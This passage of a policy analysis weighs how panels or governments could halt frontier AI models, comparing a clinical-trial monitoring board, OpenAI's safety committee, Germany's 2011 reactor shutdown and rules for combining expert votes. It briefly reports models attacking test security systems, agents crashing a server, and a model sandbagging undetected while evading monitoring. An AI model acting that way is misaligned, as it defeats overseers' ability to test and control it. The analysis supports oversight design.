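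The institute's defence was weak. A 2009 paper described how, when the institute disliked a board's recommendation, it worked with the board to revise it until the institute could accept the result. The institute has since changed its policy to let boards meet privately. In the oestrogen-alone trial, the NIH at least took responsibility for a decision its advisers disagreed about, and didn't present it as their unanimous recommendation.

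Later research also raised doubts about how widely the results applied. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, notes that most participants started treatment long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher, and that younger women may respond differently. Only 31% of women in the oestrogen-alone trial were in their fifties when they joined. Another year of treatment might have revealed a little more about this younger group. But research continued after the treatment ended, because about 78% of the surviving participants agreed to extended follow-up. Independent scientists could similarly keep testing an AI model after its deployment was halted.

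### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more formal power than a monitoring board, because it can decide as well as recommend. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that develops and sells the models. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out matching conditions. Both states demanded these conditions before they would let OpenAI restructure to raise money more easily.

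The committee can stop a release, but it is less clear whether it can stop training. The California agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including those related to developing models, but leaves the details to a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. Depending on its terms, that contract might let the committee block a training run or might cover little beyond product launches.

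**Membership.** The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named three other members in 2024: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

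Christiano also advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but he will stay out of all its model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. This avoids a conflict of interest, but if the Secretary of Commerce asked CAISI about a dangerous model, it would have to answer without one of its most experienced advisers.

**Access to evidence.** OpenAI says its leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Kolter can also attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive, but the company still chooses much of what the committee sees. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The agreement obliges the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the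 committee may be able to ask for more help.

**Use of the power.** In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He testified the following May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company hadn't resisted. He didn't disclose which models were involved or what the committee feared, so outsiders can't judge whether the committee was right.

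Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the agreement lets the committee require them. The difference would matter only if the company refused and the committee had to enforce the agreement. The committee has no published rule on how many members must agree, so it is unclear whether one worried member could delay a release or would have to persuade the others.

OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns among the company's researchers. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. The committee may have taken part in the decision, but the delay isn't evidence that it did.

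OpenAI also has not explained what the committee knew before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's responders had linked suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed three days later. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but a panel meant to prevent harm needs such warnings as they come in.

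**Independence.** Sam Altman left the committee in 2024. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, and Christiano is only a non-voting observer there, but O'Brien reported in 2025 that the other three members were also company directors. The agreement requires them to ignore shareholders' profits when they make safety decisions. This legal duty helps, but compliance is hard to check. The nonprofit also has a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, so a long delay could hurt it as well as outside investors.

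Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff and play a strong role. Calvin co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report. He isn't a neutral observer, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him during Musk's lawsuit, but his question about staff is fair and the company could easily answer it.

### How the two panels compare

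| | Women's Health Initiative board | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of harm | Strokes, cancers and other named events | Tests of ability and behaviour, and judgements about safeguards |
| Threshold | A numerical boundary for each disease | Written descriptions of dangerous abilities, with no published rule for when the committee must act |
| Access to data | Unblinded results every six months | Briefings from the company's leaders, plus information shared with its directors |
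| Independence | Outside experts, but the sponsor's staff attended | Nonprofit directors, some of whom have also been company directors |
| Who decides | The sponsor | The committee, for a release |

OpenAI sets some thresholds in advance. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and released the model two days later.

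A monitoring board's plan sets out what members should consider when a result crosses a boundary. OpenAI's plan was less complete. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI promised to update its framework before any model became Critical, but hadn't yet specified the safeguards such a model would need. The company therefore had to choose them when it had a valuable product waiting. The safeguards may have been good, but they would have been easier to trust if the company had set the standard earlier.

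### What an AI panel could copy now

An AI panel could start with the exercise that the Women's Health Initiative used. Before a model is ready, panel members could look at invented test results and say which ones would make them stop a release or a training run. One scenario might describe a model that tries to escape in one test out of a hundred, and another might describe a model that gives a beginner useful help with a virus. Members would discover their disagreements before there was any commercial pressure. They could also agree on what would happen after each result.

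Some of the resulting boundaries could be numerical. OpenAI built a test in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A panel could decide in advance how many attempts it would tolerate and how many tests it wanted. The number of tests matters because a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of almost 3%. At that rate, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would make about 35 attempts. The panel would also need to account for repeated testing, since checking every saved copy of a model for many dangers would produce some alarming results by chance.

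The panel could also have its own testers run the experiments and report directly to it, as an independent statistician reports to a monitoring board. It could meet without company staff, require immediate reports of serious incidents, and publish its votes and reasons once secrecy was no longer needed. Ellenberg notes that some monitoring boards now get legal protection for their members, who worry about lawsuits. AI panel members would probably need it too, since a mistaken halt could cost a developer billions of dollars.

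### What AI science can't yet supply

None of these steps would give the panel a measure of harm as clear as a stroke. Doctors can usually agree on whether a patient has had one, and a stroke counts the same at every review of the trial data. But AI tests become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so that test could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, and the company had to build a new version of the test from recent flaws. The draft scale for jailbreaks that followed the June dispute is a step towards a shared measure, but it covers only one kind of danger.

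OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could also underperform on purpose without being detected. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore less reassuring than a low stroke count in a clinical trial.

A trial also has a comparison group, which shows how many strokes would have happened without the drug. Scientists can't observe how many cyberattacks would have happened without a particular AI model. They can compare the model with rivals on the same tasks, as Anthropic did with Fable, but this shows only what each model can do, not what attackers would have done with it.

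Catastrophes are the hardest case because an AI panel can't wait for several of them to reveal a pattern. The Women's Health Initiative board learned that the tablets were harmful by counting the women who became ill over several years. Such a panel must rely on lesser signs, such as a model's attempts to escape from a test, and nobody knows how often those lead to disaster. Researchers could improve on this by recording which test results were followed by real incidents and which weren't. Until they have enough of these records, a panel can set a boundary in advance, but it can't calculate how much danger the boundary allows.

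## The reactor shutdown that German politicians ordered in 2011

Serious reactor accidents are rare too. On 15 March 2011, four days after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the German states with nuclear plants announced that the country's oldest reactors would close for three months. Experts had not yet worked out what the accident meant for German plants. The decision had wide public support, and none of the reactors restarted, but German courts later held that the order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful.

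### Four days from the earthquake to the shutdown

*Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), the report of an inquiry by Hesse's state parliament, reconstructs the decision from documents and testimony. On Saturday 12 March, Hesse's nuclear regulators met the state's geologists to discuss the Biblis plant. They ruled out a tsunami the size of Japan's, noted that the plant's earthquake protection was already better than it had been, and saw no need to act. The state's environment minister, Lucia Puttrich, publicly said Biblis was safe. The same day, Merkel announced a safety review of every German nuclear plant.

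On Monday Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on a law, only a few months old, that let reactors run for longer. Only one of the oldest reactors, Neckarwestheim 1, would have used up the amount of electricity the earlier law allowed it to produce, but she apparently believed that the moratorium would take them all offline. By then Gerald Hennenhöfer, a department head in the federal environment ministry, had proposed a different legal basis, and on Tuesday the plan became a shutdown of the seven oldest reactors. Federal officials had not discussed any of this with the state regulators before Monday's announcement.

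Hennenhöfer's legal basis was section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. It lets a regulator stop a plant provisionally if the plant breaks the law or its licence, or if its radiation could endanger life, health or property. The state environment ministries had to issue the orders, because German states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf and must follow its instructions. *Anordnung der vorübergehenden und endgültigen Einstellung des Betriebs von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), a paper by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the seven reactors and an eighth, Krümmel, which the government added.

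| Reactor | Owner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Neckarwestheim 1 | EnBW | Shut down on 16 March |
| Philippsburg 1 | EnBW | Shut down on 16 March |
| Isar 1 | E.ON | Shut down on 17 March |
| Unterweser | E.ON | Shut down on 18 March |
| Biblis A | RWE | Shut down on 18 March |
| Biblis B | RWE | Already stopped for maintenance since February |
| Brunsbüttel | Vattenfall | Already stopped since 2007 |
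| Krümmel | Vattenfall | Already stopped since 2007 |

The politicians therefore stopped five working reactors. RWE had already planned to keep Biblis B offline until 22 May, so the three-month order extended that reactor's outage by less than four weeks.

### What the two commissions were for

The federal environment ministry called in its technical advisers, the Reactor Safety Commission, on 17 March, when three reactors had already closed. It asked the commission to draw up requirements for a safety review and assess the results against criteria (RSK, 2023). The plants' owners carried out the review themselves (BMUV, 2012), and the commission judged it using documents from state regulators and expert organisations.

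On 17 May, two months into the halt, the commission presented mostly reassuring findings, which are summarised in the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. Fukushima's design could not cope with a tsunami of a size expected about once in 1,000 years. German plants were designed for earthquakes expected about once in 10,000 years and floods expected about once in 100,000, and they had more backup power. The commission also found no consistent link between a plant's age and its robustness, because owners had added emergency systems to the older ones. This finding weakened the politicians' reason for closing the oldest reactors first.

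But the commission had been in a hurry too, so it had to postulate most of its criteria instead of deriving them scientifically. It could not reliably assign every plant a robustness level. It also assumed that each plant matched its licence and that the owners had finished all the safety improvements required of them, both of which an inspector would want to check. The 116-page report made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants for good, according to Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*.

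Merkel had meanwhile appointed an Ethics Commission, which worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and the industrialist Jürgen Hambrecht. It questioned about 30 experts in a day-long session on live television, as DW's *Ethical question* (2011) reported. The members unanimously concluded in their report, *Germany's energy transition* (Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, 2011), that Germany could replace nuclear power with less risky sources. They recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade and keeping the closed reactors off the grid.

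The two reports are compatible, because a reactor can be much sturdier than Fukushima's and still be more dangerous than a wind farm. The engineers judged how well each plant would withstand particular events, such as a flood or the loss of all electricity, while the Ethics Commission judged whether Germans should accept the remaining risk when they had other ways to make electricity.

The Ethics Commission may have been asked a narrower question than its name suggests. It described its task as finding an ethically responsible basis for decisions about energy. But the American-German Institute's *A Country Full of Energy* says the government asked it to investigate whether a faster exit was feasible, and DW described its subject as how long Germany would need to become nuclear-free. If those accounts are right, Merkel had already decided to leave nuclear power, and the commission's advice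 to leave is weaker evidence that leaving was right.

### Why some members rejected the arithmetic

Members of the Ethics Commission disagreed about whether to multiply the size of a disaster by its probability, as the threshold formula does. Some wanted to compare nuclear power with coal, wind and other sources on all their expected harms and benefits. Others thought a nuclear disaster had no clear limit in space or time, so nobody was entitled to risk one for cheaper electricity.

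They agreed that a reasonable person need not rank options by expected harm. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people causes an average of one death a year, the same as a technology that kills one person every year. Someone can think the first is worse without having made an arithmetic mistake.

The threshold formula can work for that person. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt when measured in deaths, and she counts a single great disaster as ten times worse than the same deaths spread out, the ratio becomes 500 and the threshold falls from about 2% to about 0.2%. But the formula fails for someone who won't accept any risk of disaster to avoid a false halt, because no probability above zero would be low enough to carry on. A politician who felt this way about human extinction would want a halt if she believed there was any chance that a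 frontier model would cause it. Scientists can hardly ever rule that out, so she wouldn't need them to agree on a number.

Both groups could recommend the same policy because they thought Germany had safer alternatives. Their evidence included the shutdown itself, which the Ethics Commission said had shown that Germany could replace 8.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. They had therefore learned something about how disruptive a halt would be, but little about the danger. An AI halt might similarly show how well hospitals and companies manage without a model. But the German test was easier than it sounded, because three of the eight reactors had been idle before the accident, and a spring without blackouts is weak evidence of how the grid would cope in a cold January.

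### What closing a reactor for three months could prevent

Hennenhöfer told the Hessian inquiry that in mid-March nobody understood what had happened in Japan. Scientists' methods for calculating earthquake resistance might have been wrong, and the oldest German designs dated from the 1970s. He said the real cause of the Japanese accident turned out to be serious breaches of safety rules. He still thought the shutdown was right given what officials knew at the time.

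A rough calculation shows how much depends on his point about the methods. If an earthquake too strong for a German reactor's design comes once in 10,000 years, the chance of one in a given three months is 1 in 40,000. EnBW later claimed €261 million for the closure of its two reactors (DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*), or about €130 million each. If earthquakes are the only danger and any earthquake beyond the design causes a disaster, closing one reactor for three months is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about €5.2 trillion, roughly twice Germany's annual GDP at the time.

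If there is a 1% chance that the engineers have underestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the average probability of a disaster in those three months rises to about 1 in 3,600, and a disaster would have to cost only about €475 billion to justify the halt. That small chance of error adds more to the average than the engineers' own estimate does. An official is in a similar position when an AI model's test results are clean but the model may be hiding its abilities.

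The same doubt could justify closing any reactor or stopping any model forever, unless someone uses the halt to reduce that doubt. The Reactor Safety Commission partly did this, but the ministry had not said in March which findings would let a reactor restart. The environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, said on 14 March that he did not expect the closed plants to come back. On 30 May, the government decided to close all eight for good, according to Öko-Institut (2011). The Ethics Commission's report has the same date, and the engineers had presented theirs only 13 days earlier.

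### The order that Hesse's own officials thought unlawful

The Biblis reactors had valid licences and nobody had found a breach of the rules, so a shutdown under section 19(3) had to rest on danger. On 22 March, the parliamentary research service advised that lawyers disagreed about what counted as danger. Some thought a well-founded suspicion of danger was enough, while others required a real probability of harm. They also disagreed about whether the danger had to come from new facts or could come from a new view of old ones. But they generally accepted that a worse harm justifies action at a lower probability, a principle much like the threshold formula. In any case, the regulator had to examine each plant separately and bore the burden of showing the danger.

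Officials in Hesse doubted that they could meet this test. The federal ministry sent them a letter with reasons to use in the order. On 16 March, after the letter was sent, their outside lawyer, Siegfried de Witt, told them that the order would be unlawful but that they had to issue it. The letter was phrased as a request, but he read it as a binding instruction. The first draft of the order said that the shutdown was proportionate "because", followed by dots and a question mark instead of a reason. Guntram Finke, who led the nuclear department, told Puttrich he would rather not sign.

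Finke also proposed sending the letter to RWE that afternoon so the company could start preparing a reply. Puttrich's office told him not to, because she wanted the order quickly. He later testified that a hearing would have been futile because the federal ministry would have forced the order through whatever RWE said. He was probably right, but only because the politicians had announced the result before they asked RWE for evidence.

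RWE sued on 1 April. On 27 February 2013 the administrative court in Kassel held the order unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. The first was that the ministry had not properly heard RWE, as Hesse's law on administrative procedure required (Wieland (2014), in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*). The second was that the order was wrong in substance, because the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate.

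Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court refused on 20 December 2013. Gärditz discusses the decision in *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit* and calls the moratorium hasty. According to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, the federal judges called the missing hearing a "substantial procedural error". That error was enough to let the Kassel judgment stand, so the judges did not have to decide how strong a suspicion of danger must be to justify a shutdown. A future German minister facing an emergency would therefore know that the owner must have a chance to speak, but would have only the Kassel court's view on how much evidence to gather.

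### Who could claim compensation

The ruling did not award RWE any money. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* said a civil court would have to decide on damages, and reported RWE's estimate that the nuclear phase-out had cost it more than €1 billion in 2011. In Power Magazine's view, the decision opened the way to claims against the four states that had ordered operating reactors to shut down.

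RWE was the only owner that had challenged its shutdown order in court. EnBW said publicly in April 2011 that it doubted the moratorium was legal but would not sue. When it later sought €261 million in compensation, the judges refused because it had not immediately used every legal means to avert the loss, DW reported. Under such a rule, an AI developer that obeyed a doubtful order and negotiated quietly, as Anthropic did in June 2026, could lose its right to compensation. The rule discourages companies from letting losses build up and then claiming them from the government. It also penalizes companies that cooperate, so a law on AI halts should let a developer record an objection and keep its claim while it complies.

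E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall separately challenged the law that made the closures permanent. The Constitutional Court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) largely upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some unused production rights and wasted investments. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies, including these three, about €2.4 billion to settle their disputes over the phase-out.

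### How a halt can be popular and still unlawful

The premier of Hesse, Volker Bouffier, testified that every party in the state parliament and most of the public wanted Biblis to stay closed. The Kassel judges had no reason to doubt this, but it was irrelevant to the case because Section 19(3) is about whether a particular plant is dangerous. The public had changed its mind about whether nuclear power was worth the risk.

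The Ethics Commission wrote that the risks of nuclear energy "have not changed since Fukushima" but that people's perception of them had. This is slightly unfair to the public, because although German reactors were no more dangerous on 12 March than on 10 March, the accident gave people a good reason to trust the risk estimates less. A regulator could have used that reason in court by showing which estimate for the Biblis plant was now in doubt. The shutdown order didn't do this and relied instead on events in Japan.

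Politicians could lawfully act on the change in public opinion by passing a law. Röttgen and Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, told the inquiry that legislation would have taken weeks or months and they wanted to act at once. Merkel said that "in the mood we were all in", nobody wanted to wait eight weeks for a conclusion. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, discussed the accident on 17 March and called for an independent risk analysis (BREDL (2011)), but it changed the law only that summer. The new text, reproduced in generationengerechtigkeit.info's *Dossier Atomausstieg und Lex Asse* (2013), ended the eight reactors' right to produce power on 6 August 2011. Parliament did not have to show that any of them was about to fail in order to pass it.

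The Biblis orders had lapsed on 18 June, so for seven weeks no order or law kept Biblis B closed. RWE's chief executive asked Bouffier what would happen if the company restarted the reactor. Bouffier wrote back that RWE had the right to restart it but that the regulator would take action against the company, partly on the federal ministry's behalf. Röttgen later testified that he had not agreed to this and that the state can do nothing against someone who has a right. RWE left the reactor off. An AI developer that depends on a government for contracts and permits might likewise obey a letter that no court would enforce.

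### The case for elected decision-makers

The Ethics Commission reported that after Fukushima even citizens outside the anti-nuclear movement no longer wanted to leave decisions about the possibility of an uncontrollable disaster to expert committees. In Hesse, the experts assessed the Biblis nuclear plant and found it safe, but they could not decide for the public how much risk was acceptable.

Elected leaders can also reverse their own policies quickly. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier, and reconsidering that took some courage or some fear of the voters. A regulator bound by existing licences could not have reopened the decision. Because Merkel involved the premiers of the affected states, the shutdown went ahead within days with little open resistance from them.

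Elections can distort how politicians use such power, even though they are
supposed to punish its misuse. Baden-Württemberg, where the first two reactors closed, voted on 27 March, 11 days after it shut them down. The governing Christian Democrats lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. The testimony doesn't prove that Merkel acted for electoral reasons, and a government with no election ahead might have done the same after watching reactor buildings explode on television. But the timing gave her party a strong reason to act before the vote, regardless of what the engineers might find in May.

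Alarm can also lead politicians to choose the wrong target. They chose which reactors to shut down by age, a rule that was easy to explain on television, but the Reactor Safety Commission found that age was a poor guide to robustness. If leaders halted the largest AI models after a frightening incident, they might spare a smaller model with weaker safeguards.

Accountability was weaker than the theory suggests. President Carter had strengthened the chairman of the US nuclear commission partly so that the public could hold one person responsible. In Germany, Hesse's leaders insisted they had only carried out a federal decision, while the federal government denied taking the decision over from the states. Voters could see that politicians had closed the reactors but would have struggled to say who was to blame for the unlawful order.

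Most of these problems came from how the politicians acted, and elected officials could make such a decision without them. A law on AI could let a minister order a pause of two or three weeks on a reasoned suspicion about a particular model, after giving its developer a day to respond. The legislature would have to vote on any longer halt after receiving the technical findings. Members could still vote out of fear, but each member's vote would be public.

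## How the rule for combining expert opinions changes the outcome

A law that lets a group order an emergency halt must specify how many members have to agree. Suppose five experts test the same model and two conclude that it is dangerous. The model stops if the law requires one or two votes, but keeps running if it requires three. The EU's scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, but a majority isn't always the best rule.

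### Five experts and five possible rules

Suppose each expert recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly calls a safe one dangerous 20% of the time. Suppose also that they err independently, so one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well AI experts judge danger.

If one vote is enough, the panel misses a danger only when all five experts miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, of dangerous models. But it leaves a safe model alone only when all five get it right, so it stops 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of safe ones. If the rule requires three votes, the chance of catching a danger is the sum of three cases:

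- exactly three experts see it: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four see it: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five see it: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

The total is 94%. Suppose 5% of the models that reach the panel are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are then dangerous and 950 are safe.

| Votes needed | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Missed dangers per 1,000 models | False halts per 1,000 models |
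|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% | 0.02 | 639 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26% | 0.3 | 250 |
| 3 | 94% | 5.8% | 2.9 | 55 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 34 | 0.3 |

Each time the law reduces the number of votes needed for a halt by one, the panel stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if a missed danger is bad enough to justify the extra false halts.

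| Change in the rule | Extra dangers caught | Extra false halts | False halts per extra danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes to four | 20.48 | 6.08 | 0.3 |
| Four votes to three | 10.24 | 48.64 | 4.75 |
| Three votes to two | 2.56 | 194.56 | 76 |
| Two votes to one | 0.32 | 389.12 | 1,216 |

Requiring three votes to halt is therefore the best rule when a missed danger is about 5 to 76 times as harmful as a false halt. Requiring two votes is best from 76 to about 1,200 times, and requiring one is best only above that. If the ratio is 50, the three-vote rule's 2.9 missed dangers and 55 false halts per 1,000 models do as much harm as about 200 false halts (2.9 × 50 + 55). The two-vote rule does as much harm as 266 false halts, and the one-vote rule as much as 640.

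*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's chance of being right, q the chance of being wrong and d the margin. With p at 80% and q at 20%, each vote of margin multiplies the odds by four. If the chance of danger before the vote is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. A vote of three to two for danger raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A vote of three to two against lowers them to 1 to 76, or about 1.3%. A panel that votes three to two for danger is therefore probably wrong, but a decision-maker whose threshold for halting is a 2% chance of danger should still order the halt.

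The number of votes to require depends as much on the share of models that are dangerous as on how bad each kind of error is. If only 1% of models were dangerous, requiring three votes would be best when a missed danger was between about 25 and 400 times as bad as a false halt. A panel that checks every new model should therefore require more votes than one that sees only models an auditor has already flagged. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when both possibilities are equally likely, which is not a safe assumption about the next frontier model.

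### When experts share their mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that seems to favour large panels. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 80% of the time, for example, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters, 94% with five and 98% with nine.

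AI experts don't err independently, even if they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences several voters at once, including shared evidence, concepts and methods, tends to make their mistakes alike. Panel members may have trained in the same few laboratories, worked for the same company or read the same test results. If a tenth of dangerous models hide their abilities well enough to pass every test, even a thousand experts who rely on those tests will miss about a tenth of the dangers. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Ladha showing that a majority can still do better than the average voter when votes are correlated, but that strong correlation can keep the majority from becoming almost certain to be right.

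*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in AI models that act as judges. Nine models from seven developers decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges is worth roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

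People seem to vote more independently than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes. The task was very different from judging catastrophic risk, and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to an AI safety panel. But a government that asked several AI models to review a rival model would have good reason to worry that their votes were not independent.

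To see how shared evidence affects a vote, suppose that half the time all five experts follow one source, such as the developer's own test report, which is right 80% of the time. The other half of the time they judge separately, as before.

| Experts who see danger | Probability of danger if they always judge separately | Probability of danger if they share a source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 23% |
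| 4 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.9% |

Unanimity loses most of its value as evidence when the experts may all be following the same source. A four-to-one vote that there is danger is then stronger evidence than a five-to-zero vote, because the dissent shows that they didn't all share one. A unanimous vote that there is no danger is weaker evidence too, and leaves a 0.9% chance of danger. That is enough to justify a halt if missing a real danger is more than about 107 times as bad as halting unnecessarily. At Three Mile Island, Roger Mattson's four consultants all made the same mistake about oxygen. Before counting votes, a decision-maker should ask what each expert relied on.

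Discussion among the experts spreads evidence, which usually improves each expert's judgement, but it also leads them to share more mistakes. A panel could record its members' findings before and after they talk, so that the decision-maker can see whether five people reached a conclusion separately or one persuaded the other four.

The rule can also affect how honestly experts vote. Under a unanimity rule, an expert who finds no danger can change the result only if the other four have all voted for a halt. In that case, if they judged independently, the danger is 77% likely even after counting her own doubts, so she has a reason to vote against her own finding. If every expert reasons this way, the votes no longer show what the experts found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt that this is common, including that people often care about voting sincerely.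 A law could reduce the temptation by requiring experts to submit their findings before they vote on the halt.

### If any one body can order a halt

Several bodies may have the power to halt a model without anyone else's agreement. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and ten states gave their attorneys general a similar power, twelve officials could each stop the same model. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a given safe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them stops it is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

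*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this can happen even if every official is acting for the common good. Each person's estimate of an action's value contains some error. When any one of them can act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate decides, and that estimate is probably too high. In the paper's model, the errors follow a bell curve. If an action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person would wrongly take it about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody takes it rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

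The curse also works in reverse, because a rule that lets any one member block a halt gives the decision to whoever is least worried. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed", and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example. In the panel of five, giving each member a veto is the same as requiring unanimity for a halt, which catches only a third of dangerous models.

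Developers also face a version of the curse. If several companies could each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic company is likely to release it first. Giving one government the power to stop the release helps correct for this, but giving that power to each of twelve governments may overcorrect.

One remedy is for everyone to share evidence. Another is for each official to allow for the unilateralist's curse, the bias that arises when any one of many people can act, as sensible bidders at an auction do when they offer less than they think an item is worth. If twelve officials can each halt a model and only one wants to, that official should ask why the other eleven haven't. Officials could also agree to follow a majority vote, which did nearly as well as perfect knowledge in a simulation with five people. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would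 remove this bias. Giving the power to a single official would too, but it wouldn't correct that official's own errors.

The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that many valuable things in history began with people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes the same objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the past may have had too little independent action for other reasons, such as deference to authority, so the curse may have pushed it closer to the right level.

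Ellsberg's case is a good argument for letting one person raise an alarm about an AI model. It is a weaker argument for letting one body shut the model down, because a halt, unlike a warning, imposes a decision on everyone. A law could let any panel member force a vote but require two or three votes to halt the model.

### Averaging the experts' probabilities

A yes-or-no vote does not record how likely each expert thinks the danger is. If the threshold for a halt is 2%, an expert who puts the danger at 3% and one who puts it at 90% both vote for a halt. A panel could instead collect probabilities and average them, but there are several ways to do that.

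The three scientists' estimates of the danger, 1%, 3% and 30%, have an ordinary average of 11%, a median of 3% and a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 4.5%. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt, all three figures exceed the threshold for halting, so the choice of rule makes no difference. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9%, and only the ordinary average supports a halt.

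The choice of rule matters most when experts are far apart. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 0.1. Suppose two advisers disagreed about a particular model as much as the worried and sceptical groups did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average would be 10% and their geometric mean 1.5%, so with a threshold of 2%, only the ordinary average would trigger a halt.

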